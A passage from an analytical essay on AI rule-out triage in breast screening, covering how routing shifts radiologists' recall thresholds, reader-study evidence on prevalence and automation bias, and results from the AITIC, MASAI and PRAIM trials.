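With a relative utility of 162, this rule means a radiologist should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 163, or about 0.6%. Routing does not change that threshold, so the radiologist should treat an image differently after routing only if the same image now indicates a different chance of cancer.

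### When the same image means a higher chance of cancer

The shadow described earlier is ten times as common in cancers as in healthy breasts. If half of all cancers show it, then among 1,000 women, 3.5 with cancer and about 50 without will have it.

An AI that detects the shadow as well as the radiologist does might send the radiologist every exam that shows it. The radiologist then sees the same 53 women with the shadow as before, and their chance of cancer is still 6.6%, even though the base rate on the list has risen. If the AI's score is unrelated to the shadow, the AI sends the radiologist 97% of the women with the shadow who have cancer and 40% of those who don't. That leaves 3.4 with cancer and about 20 without, so the chance rises to 14.7%.

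For any appearance an image might have, routing multiplies the odds of cancer by this factor:

share passed on among cancers that look like this ÷ share passed on among healthy exams that look like this

If the AI's score contains no information beyond what the radiologist can see, two exams that look alike to the radiologist are equally likely to be passed on by the AI, even if only one contains cancer. The factor is therefore 1, and the radiologist's threshold on the evidence should not change.

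At the other extreme, the AI and the radiologist are independent given the true state. Among healthy women their scores are unrelated, and the same holds among women with cancer. The factor is then 0.97 / 0.396, or about 2.45, for every image. On the graph with the two bell curves, each standard deviation of extra suspicion multiplies the odds of cancer by e to the power d′, which is about 12 when d′ is 2.5. To use the extra information fully, the radiologist should lower the threshold by:

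ln(2.45) / 2.5 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations

In this calculation, the relative utility does not affect how far a radiologist should move a threshold that was right before routing. The shift is the same whether finding a cancer is worth 162 false recalls or 50.

The slope in the formula falls from 0.88 to 0.36 in either case, even when the threshold should not move. The threshold can stay the same because the ROC curve for the retained exams also depends on which exams the AI removed. If the AI removed only healthy exams that the radiologist would not have found suspicious, the same false recalls make up a larger share of the remaining healthy exams. The curve becomes about 2.45 times flatter at each level of suspicion, so its slope at the old threshold already matches the formula's new value.

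The next table applies both extremes to the imaginary radiologist with a d′ of 2.5, who starts with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 93%.

| Out of 1,000 women | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.9 | 66 |
| Independent AI, same threshold | 5.7 | 26 |
| Independent AI, threshold 0.36 lower | 6.2 | 50 |
| AI that adds nothing, same threshold | 5.9 | 66 |
| AI that adds nothing, threshold 0.36 lower | 6.4 | 126 |

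With the independent AI and a lower threshold, the radiologist reads 60% fewer exams, finds more cancers than before and recalls fewer healthy women. A simulation that left the readings unchanged would produce only the second row, where fewer cancers are found. Lowering the threshold causes about 48 false recalls for each extra cancer found with the independent AI, and about 120 with the AI that adds nothing.

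Whether 120 false recalls are too many for one more detected cancer depends on how many false recalls detecting a cancer is worth (the relative utility). This radiologist's starting threshold is the best one if that number is about 76, in which case 48 false recalls per additional cancer would be acceptable and 120 would be too many. If the number is 162, the radiologist should have been recalling more women even without an AI.

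Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to lower their thresholds as the base rate rises. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) looked for this response in practising radiologists. Fan and colleagues argue that a simulation gives a lower bound on the utility of a rule-out device, because readers would adjust their thresholds only to do better. That holds if radiologists move their thresholds in the right direction and by a sensible amount. A radiologist who lowers the threshold by 0.36 because of the base rate, whatever the AI adds, could bring the utility below that bound.

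### How far the AI and the radiologist agree

Real AI systems fall between the two extremes. Mastrianni and colleagues measured the correlation between AI scores and radiologists' assessments in three collections of mammograms, each with a different AI. The last column below shows how far the threshold should drop for the imaginary AI and radiologist at each of these correlations, assuming joint normal distributions.

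| Mammograms | Correlation on healthy exams | Correlation on cancers | Best drop in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory University, US | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Radboud University, Netherlands | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

These drops are closer to the 0.36 of full independence than to zero, so the AI systems seem to add a good deal to what radiologists see. But the correlations are rough. The Swedish radiologists recorded only whether to recall each woman, and the Emory radiologists used a few broad categories. Such coarse answers tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. The Dutch readers rated their suspicion from 0 to 100, so 0.22 is perhaps the most believable figure, although it comes from one radiologist's readings of 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

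Correlation also affects how well the pair performs at any given threshold. A rule-out device works better when the AI and the radiologist agree on cancers and disagree on healthy women, because the radiologist would then have missed most of the cancers that the AI clears, and the AI clears many of the radiologist's false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that the opposite pattern is better for an AI that recalls women automatically, which is most useful when it catches cancers that the radiologist overlooks.

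The Swedish data come close to the ideal for a rule-out device. With a cut-off that cleared half of the healthy women, specificity rose from about 89% to 94%, and sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any of four breast-density groups. At Emory, clearing half of the healthy exams raised specificity from 77% to 88% but reduced sensitivity from 76% to 70%. The Emory AI agreed less with radiologists about cancers than the Swedish AI did, and was also worse at telling cancers from healthy exams.

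All these figures assume that radiologists keep the same threshold after routing, which Mastrianni and colleagues call "an unlikely assumption". They therefore treat each ROC curve as a range of possible operating points for radiologists.

### Making up for the cancers that the AI clears

Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggested that clinics might lower the recall threshold to offset the cancers the AI had cleared. They thought clinics might be able to do this without raising the overall recall rate, because the AI also removes some false recalls.

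At a cut-off that cleared 36% of the exams in Bernstein's data, the exams Mirai cleared included 30 cancers that radiologists had caught and 2,444 false recalls. The remaining exams contained another 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. If suspicion is normally distributed among exams with and without cancer, lowering the radiologists' recall threshold by about 0.17 standard deviations would catch 30 of those and add about 2,200 false recalls. The clinic would then find as many cancers as before, recall slightly fewer healthy women, and read 41,127 fewer exams.

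After an experiment in which radiologists read exams with and without routing, Bernstein and colleagues propose that a regulator could set the AI's cut-off at the point where extra detections balance lost ones. At the cut-off where Mirai cleared 61% of the exams, the cleared exams included 93 cancers that radiologists had caught. The remaining exams contained only 91 cancers that radiologists had missed, so even recalling every remaining woman could not have made up the loss.

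## Radiologists reading a list in which half the women had cancer

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested how breast radiologists read mammograms when cancer is very common. They took 758 screening exams from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. The hospital's records showed its radiologists' original decisions, made when these exams were scattered among thousands from healthy women.

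Three radiologists then read all 758 exams afresh. As in ordinary Swedish screening, two people read each exam separately, and any exam that either flagged went to a joint discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Six weeks later they read the same exams again, this time with a commercial AI from Lunit.

The table shows the decisions after discussion, except for the last row, which shows the exams that the AI flagged by itself. The last two columns are calculated from the counts. As in the driving experiments, c measures the threshold, and a higher c means a more conservative threshold.

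| Who read the exams | Cancers recalled, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | +0.93 |
| Study radiologists | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | +0.20 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | +0.63 |

(The paper's abstract gives the original specificity as 323 out of 379, a misprint for 373.)

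Without the AI, the study radiologists caught 75 more cancers than the original readers and recalled 118 more healthy women. Their threshold for recalling a woman was 1.15 standard deviations lower, and they were also worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women. They recalled 124 healthy women while catching 81% of the cancers. If only their threshold had changed, catching that many cancers would have meant recalling about 23 healthy women.

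The size of that second change, the drop in d′, is less certain because the formula for d′ assumes that the curves for healthy and cancerous exams are equally wide. Some women who were diagnosed two years later probably had nothing visible on the mammogram, and radiologists could flag those cancers only by luck, however low their threshold. If a fifth of the cancers were invisible, d′ for the visible ones would still have dropped from about 2.9 to 1.9. Invisible cancers could explain the whole drop only if they made up about 28% of the total and the study radiologists caught practically every visible one, which seems unlikely given that they spent about 20 seconds on an exam.

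### Did the radiologists sense that cancer was common?

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and subconsciously lowered their thresholds. They do not report whether the recall rate rose during the reading, which would have tested this explanation directly.

Other reader studies give little support to the word "gradually". *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal. In the three studies with the longest sessions, readers became less inclined to call images abnormal as they went on. Over 100 chest X-rays, for instance, their sensitivity fell by eight percentage points. In the two sets of mammogram readings, with sessions of 27 and about 50 exams, readers became neither more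 nor less inclined to call exams abnormal, although in the 27-exam sessions they improved on both normal and abnormal exams.

The Stockholm radiologists may instead have expected many cancers from the first exam. Two of the three co-wrote the paper, and researchers usually include many cancers in such studies because they would otherwise need thousands of exams. Feedback is unlikely to have taught them the base rate, since the paper describes none. In Lyu's experiments, people without feedback did not follow the base rate in the usual way. However, a radiologist can recognise a large, obvious tumour without feedback, and so can notice a run of cancers.

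The study differed from the clinic in more than the base rate. The original radiologists knew each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The study radiologists had neither this information nor her earlier mammograms, which show whether a suspicious patch is new or has looked the same for years. None of them had done the original readings, and there were only three, so one person's habits could greatly affect the result.

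Missing information should make readers worse at both detecting cancer and clearing healthy women, so it can explain the falls in specificity and d′ but not the 20-point rise in sensitivity. Readers must also have lowered their threshold for recall. The base rate could have caused this, but so could the study setting, where a false recall doesn't frighten anyone, lead to a biopsy or prompt a screening programme to complain about the recall rate.

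Much of the lost specificity seems to have come from joint discussions that no longer filtered out false alarms. In the original screening, at least one reader flagged 17 of the 379 healthy women, and the discussion cleared 11 of them. The study radiologists flagged 126 healthy women, and their discussions cleared two. If they had cleared the same share as in the original screening, only about 44 healthy women would have been recalled, for a specificity of 88%, though 17 cases are too few for an exact comparison. Earlier mammograms would be useful in these discussions, and so would a reason to worry about recalling a healthy woman.

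### The same cases in the clinic and in the laboratory

In 2003 David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a laboratory experiment in which radiologists looked for several abnormalities on chest X-rays. The base rates ranged from 2% to 28%, a 19-fold difference in odds. The researchers found no effect on accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. Like d′, this area can stay the same while a reader's threshold moves.

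*The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalyzed the data to see how confident the readers had been. According to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), the readers' confidence ratings did change with the base rate, in a way that fits a shift in their threshold.

Evans and her colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with invented patient names, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal screening queue of a large American teaching hospital. They added them slowly enough that the base rate rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it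 was an experiment.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of the base rate from that of the setting. Cancer in half of a clinic's exams would have revealed the experiment, and a laboratory session at 1% would have needed thousands of healthy exams. They argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, so motivation cannot explain why they missed more cancers in the clinic. That is reasonable, but an uninterrupted session could also help a radiologist concentrate. In the pooled figures, radiologists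 were more willing to call an exam abnormal in the laboratory, where their threshold was 0.44 standard deviations more liberal. They were also better at telling cancer from healthy exams there, with a d′ of 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic.

In Stockholm d′ fell, but the radiologists there also lost access to earlier images. The American radiologists saw the same images in both settings, including an earlier mammogram for 46% of the cases. Gur also found that accuracy stayed the same at different base rates. Together, these findings suggest that missing information, rather than the high share of cancers, caused much of the fall in Stockholm.

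In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also from Gur's group, nine radiologists reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, along with others they had not. They had performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

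Soh's own experiment gave readers the same information they had in the clinic, except when it tested the effect of removing earlier mammograms. Ten Australian readers of screening mammograms each reread 200 exams from their own past work, about 10% of which came from women with cancer. Agreement with their original decisions was slightly lower when they could not see the earlier mammograms. Sensitivity tended to be higher than in the clinic, though not significantly, and specificity hardly changed, even without the earlier images.

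Those readers faced no consequences either, and some lacked earlier images, yet they did not start recalling healthy women in large numbers. The obvious difference is that their base rate was 10%, compared with 50% in Stockholm. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Soh and colleagues deliberately included many exams that each reader had got wrong. People tend to correct some old mistakes on a second attempt, which could have hidden a drop in specificity.

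### Changing only what readers expect

A cleaner test of the explanation keeps the images the same and changes what radiologists believe about them. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen were abnormal, but the radiologists were told a different number each time. When they expected more abnormalities, they looked at more places and spent longer on the images, but their accuracy, again measured by the ROC curve, did not change. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, in *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, used the patient's clinical history to raise expectations, and radiologists then reported too many lung nodules.

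Results are mostly similar in newer work where the base rate actually differed. In *Hip fracture or not?*, published in 2023, medical staff judged sets of X-rays in which either 20% or 80% showed a fracture. Experts were more willing to call a fracture when fractures were common, but their ability to distinguish X-rays with and without fractures (d′) did not change. Novices did the opposite and called more fractures when fractures were rare.

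One experiment goes against the pattern. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists search for three kinds of lesion that appeared in 2% to 40% of the images. They missed the most common kind more often than the others.

### From half the list to one exam in 59

Jeremy Wolfe, the psychologist behind many of the baggage experiments, pointed out in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that no rule-out device produces a list like the one in Stockholm. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes his estimate that clearing half the exams in a North American programme would raise the base rate only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Wolfe added that it would be interesting to know whether readers behaved as if the rate were much higher.

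The shifts in these studies can be roughly scaled to the imaginary AI if a radiologist's threshold moves in proportion to the logarithm of the odds of cancer, which nobody has tested at such low base rates. Going from 0.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by 142, while the imaginary AI multiplies them by about 2.5. The Stockholm shift of 1.15 standard deviations therefore becomes about 0.2, and the American shift of 0.44 becomes about 0.1. For the real AI systems in the previous section, the best shift was between 0.2 and 0.3, so radiologists might move their thresholds in the right direction but not quite far enough. They would move them even less if the lack of consequences caused part of the shift in either study.

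### When the reader also sees the AI's opinion

In the second session, the Stockholm radiologists could see the AI's score for each exam and its marks on any suspicious areas, and their readings moved part of the way back towards the original ones. Researchers had set the AI's cut-off in an earlier study so that its specificity matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The AI flagged 276 of the 758 exams, compared with the 444 that the radiologists had flagged without it.

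Their threshold moved back by a little over a third of the original shift. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women, but also 23 fewer women with cancer (they missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed). Two radiologists read each exam, and across all exams they withdrew 168 flags and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 were on women with cancer. Most of those flags had marked mild suspicion, and readers rarely withdrew one that rested on several signs. The number of invasive cancers the radiologists caught fell from 134 to 119 for tumours of up to 15 millimetres, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones.

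The radiologists' d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8 with AI, so the AI seems to have given them useful information as well as a stricter example to follow. Practice may also have helped, because the session with AI always came second, after the radiologists had already seen every exam.

On a list with as many cancers as healthy women, avoiding 71 false recalls meant missing 23 more cancers, a terrible trade-off of about three to one. But among the 400 exams that the imaginary AI leaves for the radiologist, healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 58 to 1. The same changes in sensitivity and specificity would then avoid about 180 false recalls for each additional cancer missed, slightly better than the 162 that Fan and colleagues used as the break-even point. The real ratio would probably be worse, because radiologists who had not become so quick to recall women would have fewer false recalls to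 avoid.

Some of this pull towards the AI may be sensible. Suppose the same AI clears the 600 lowest-scoring exams and shows its flags on the other 400. If it were as accurate as the AI in Stockholm, it would flag about 44 of those 400 exams, containing 4.8 of the 7 cancers. The 356 unflagged exams would contain about two cancers, a base rate of 0.6%. That is close to the rate in ordinary screening, so an ordinary threshold would suit those exams quite well.

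The risk is that radiologists will miss those two cancers, which only they can catch. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten British screening readers using an AI from the same company. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%. If radiologists reacted the same way to the unflagged exams in the example, they would find on average 0.8 of the two cancers instead of 1.4.

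The British readers sometimes disagreed with the AI, though. On 14 healthy exams that it had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they had become less willing to recall women even when the AI had flagged their exams. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise companies to choose cut-offs that miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss a false flag. The researchers also warn against adding more marks, which slowed the readers down.

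However, a more sensitive AI setting may not make readers more sensitive. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, experts found significantly more abnormalities with an AI tuned for specificity but not with one tuned for sensitivity. One explanation the researchers offer is that the experts paid less attention to the sensitive version because it flagged so much.

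## Three screening programmes that route mammograms by AI score

Three large European studies have used AI scores to route mammograms in live breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every exam. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, no radiologist read the exams that the AI scored as low-risk. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, one radiologist read the low-risk exams. In the PRAIM study in Germany, two radiologists still read them, but the software could label them "normal".

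| | AITIC | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 31,301 | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Comparison | Both methods on every exam | Random assignment | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |
| What the AI score changed | 64% of exams not read | 92% of exams read once | 57% of exams tagged normal |
| Number of readings | 63.6% lower | 44.2% lower | Unchanged |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 6.3 and 7.3 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 |
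| Women recalled, without and with AI | 4.8% and 5.5% | 1.9% and 2.1% | 3.8% and 3.7% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, without and with AI | Not assessable | 1.76 and 1.55 | Follow-up still to come |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. They are the best available sign of what a programme missed.

### Córdoba: exams that no radiologist reads

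In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Elías-Cabot and her colleagues describe two strategies that they ran side by side. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other, the commercial AI Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

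According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI cleared 19,917 exams and left 11,384 for radiologists, which cut readings from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy.

It also recalled 14.8% more women, with a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 5%, so the recall rate was not "noninferior", the statistical term for a result reliably within such a margin. AuntMinnie reported that it was noninferior, contrary to the paper's abstract.

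About 13.2% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. That implies roughly 220 extra recalls, of which 30 found a cancer and 190 did not. About six false recalls per extra cancer is very good by the standard of Fan and colleagues, who valued a detected cancer at 111 false recalls in European screening. But some of the extra detections may be worth less than that, because detection of invasive cancers rose by only 10%, while detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose by 35%.

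The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which the AI strategy missed 24 and the standard strategy missed 54. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the AI's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 54 with only 11 of the 24, those in exams that the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists had read with the AI's help. The 11 were probably subtle, since in ten cases only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer.

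With those 11 cancers removed, the 11,384 retained exams contained 241 cancers, a base rate of 2.1%. The rate across all the exams was 0.8%, so routing multiplied the odds of cancer among the retained exams by about 2.7, close to the 2.5 for the imaginary AI. Counting cancers that neither strategy found would raise both rates slightly.

### Did the radiologists lower their threshold?

The AI in Córdoba only cleared exams, so it could not add recalls. Every extra recall came from radiologists who judged an exam differently from those in the standard strategy. The difference between the two groups of readers must have been larger than 14.8%, because the AI strategy lost all the recalls that standard readers had made among the 19,917 cleared exams.

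How much larger depends on how many of the roughly 1,300 false recalls under the standard strategy came from the cleared exams. The share was about half in the studies by Yala and Bernstein, but only 17% for the exams tagged as normal in PRAIM's comparison group. If the share in Córdoba was between these figures, the standard readers recalled about 650 to 1,080 healthy women from the retained exams. The readers with AI recalled about 1,500 from the same exams, or 1.4 to 2.3 times as many.

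They also found more of the 241 cancers there, 228 compared with the standard readers' 187. If each pair of readers is treated as one reader, these figures imply a threshold 0.5 to 0.65 standard deviations lower than the standard readers'. If another 50 cancers in the retained exams were missed under both strategies, the difference falls to 0.3 to 0.45.

That is more than the base rate alone would be expected to cause. Scaling down the shifts from the Stockholm and American studies to a similar change in the odds gave only 0.1 to 0.2. The scaling is crude, but it suggests that something else made the Córdoba readers more willing to recall women.

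The AI's marks on suspicious areas are the obvious possible explanation for the higher recall rate in AITIC. The Córdoba programme had already tried the same AI as an aid for radiologists who still read every exam. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, give the recall rate in that study as 6.1% with the AI and 5.4% without. This relative increase of 13% is almost the same as in AITIC, even though the case mix didn't change.

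However, the marks may not explain everything. The earlier study cleared no exams, so it lost no false recalls that way. AITIC did clear exams, and its readers had to make up for the recalls lost with them before the total could rise. On the other hand, low AI scores may have reassured readers in the earlier study, which would have hidden part of the marks' effect on suspicious exams. The earlier study also compared women with a matched group from previous years, whereas AITIC compared two readings of the same exam.

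Córdoba's local rules made its recall rate unusually sensitive to any change in the readers. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the report on the earlier study, the programme has no joint discussion of doubtful exams, and either reader can recall a woman alone. In ordinary screening in Stockholm, such discussions had filtered out most false alarms. The AI strategy in Córdoba had no automatic recalls, so they can't explain the increase there.

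The results also differed by type of image. In AITIC, 17,333 women had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. With digital mammograms, the AI strategy recalled an extra 1.3% of women and found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, neither the recall rate nor the detection rate changed much.

This seems to count against the base rate as the cause. The AI cleared 62% of the mammography exams and 66% of the tomosynthesis exams, so cancer became more common among the exams left to read in both groups, and the effect of a lower recall threshold should have appeared in both. But the readers may have changed even though total recalls stayed stable. Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in tomosynthesis, and the AI strategy still found about as many tomosynthesis cancers as the standard one,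 so its readers must have found around ten more in the exams they read. They may also have recalled more healthy women from those exams, enough to replace the false recalls that the AI had removed.

In the earlier Córdoba study, the recall rate for mammography alone rose only from 6.2% to 6.6%, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. About half the exams were tomosynthesis, so the recall rate for those must have risen by more. This is the reverse of the pattern in AITIC, so the Córdoba study doesn't support a simple rule about image types either.

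Researchers could settle much of this with AITIC's records. Standard readers also read every exam, so the researchers could count the standard strategy's false recalls among the 11,384 retained exams and measure the shift instead of guessing at it, as above. They could also check the location of each recalled finding. If the extra recalls were nearly all for areas that the AI had marked, the marks caused them. If readers also recalled more women for unmarked areas, their threshold had probably moved. A gradual rise in recalls over the first weeks would suggest that readers were learning the new base rate.

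The radiologists using AI may not have worked from the shortened list. Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes "double reading of all cases with and without Transpara software". If these radiologists also read the low-risk exams, and the researchers then ignored those readings, they never worked from a list with 2.1% cancers. The published count of 22,768 readings suggests that they did work from the shorter list. A new trial could separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the AI's marks by giving some radiologists the full list and others the shortened one, each with and without marks.

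### Sweden: one list with many cancers and one with almost none

Of the three studies, only MASAI randomly assigned women to a reading method. It used the same version of Transpara as AITIC. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read exams scored 10. Readers could see every score, and for exams scored 8 or higher they could also turn on the AI's marks after a first look at the images.

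The trial's designers wanted to change the radiologists' thresholds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was at each score would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk exams and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. They cited the American experiment in which radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

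Their first analysis, of about 80,000 women, gives results by score for the half screened with AI. The percentages are shares of all exams at each score, calculated from their counts.

| AI score | Exams | Exams per cancer found | Women recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 5,077 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 212 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 14 | 14.5% | 7.2% |

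The same radiologists worked with base rates of about 0.02% and 7%, a far wider range than in Córdoba. They recalled healthy women nine times as often at the top score as at scores of 1 to 7. This does not prove that they used different thresholds, since healthy women with a high score presumably have more suspicious-looking mammograms. Nobody ran the AI on the other half of the women, so the comparison that would test the designers' idea is missing. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms for reanalysis with newer software. Running the original software on the comparison group's mammograms would show how often two radiologists without AI recalled healthy women at each score.

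In the full trial, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers and recalled 772 healthy women, compared with 262 cancers and 765 healthy women for radiologists without it. A lower threshold alone would have increased false recalls as well as cancers found, so the AI must have helped radiologists distinguish women with cancer from healthy women. The nearly equal false-recall totals could still be the result of opposite shifts at high and low scores, as the designers hoped. One reader also tends to make fewer false recalls than two, whatever the reader's threshold.

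MASAI came closer than AITIC to having automatic recalls. Its radiologists were told to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They followed this loosely, recalling only 39% of those women. In the first analysis, 136 of the 189 women recalled had cancer. The instruction must have somewhat lowered the radiologists' recall threshold for these exams, apart from anything they inferred from the base rate.

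*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group over two years of follow-up. This met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

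Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the percentage of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or not at all. They raise the AI group's sensitivity even though they would not have counted as missed without AI.

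### Germany: a label that says "normal"

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied Vara's software at 12 German sites. The software tagged about 57% of exams as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before opening an exam. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those exams normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

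Radiologists with the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others (medians 16 and 30 seconds). All exams stayed on the reading list, so the gap is some evidence that a label alone changes how much effort people make. The evidence is limited because exams that an AI finds clearly normal are probably easier for people too, and would take less time even without a tag. Reading times in the comparison group would have shown how much of the 28-second gap was due to the images, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure them. The software also had a separate tab that showed normal-tagged exams one after another for quick reading. This may have shortened reading times too, because people give up a search sooner when targets are rare.

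The reading times show that counting exams overstates how much work an AI takes away. Exams tagged normal made up 59% of those in the AI group but, at these speeds, a little under half the reading time, so an AI that cleared them all would still leave radiologists with more than half the work.

Faster reading may have led radiologists to miss cancers in exams tagged normal. They found 20 cancers in 154,891 of these exams in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group. If radiologists had simply applied a stricter threshold for recall, the AI group should also have had a lower recall rate for these exams, but its rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.1%. Less careful reading could explain why they found fewer cancers without recalling fewer women. But the numbers of cancers are small enough for the difference to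 be chance, and the two groups had different readers and somewhat different patients.

The benefit of the safety net probably far outweighed any harm from such haste. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the whole difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second reader would surely have noticed some. The warnings appeared only after a radiologist had made a first judgement, so the AI could help detect more cancers without a general change in the radiologist's threshold.

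PRAIM's recall results need more caution than those of the two trials, because radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the AI software. Some read the normal-tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. The raw recall rate was 4.4% in the AI group and 3.8% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for who had read each exam and how the AI had tagged it, the AI group's rate was 3.7%, slightly lower than the other group's. Their checks support the adjustment, but it reverses the direction of the result.

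Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher. When Córdoba did leave such exams unread, recalls rose by 15%. Vara's software and the German consensus meetings may explain some of the difference, but the calculation also assumed that radiologists' behaviour would stay the same.

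The same problem affects summaries of the wider literature. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies in which an AI decided how many people would read an exam, and found that recalls fell by 11% on average. All the retrospective triage simulations in their review show a fall, while MASAI, the only triage study with real readings, shows a slight rise that could be due to chance. But recalls can fall in live use too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, reports a 20% fall in a Danish programme. It attributes such differences to where programmes set the AI's cut-off and how they resolve disagreements between readers.

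### Readers over time, and the exams they no longer see

None of the three studies tracked the radiologists' thresholds over time. MASAI provides limited evidence, because its two analyses make it possible to compare the first 80,000 women with the last 26,000. The figures below are the final counts minus the earlier ones, and are reliable only if later corrections to the early counts were small.

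| | First 80,000 women | Last 26,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Healthy women recalled, with AI | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Healthy women recalled, without AI | 1.5% | 1.2% |

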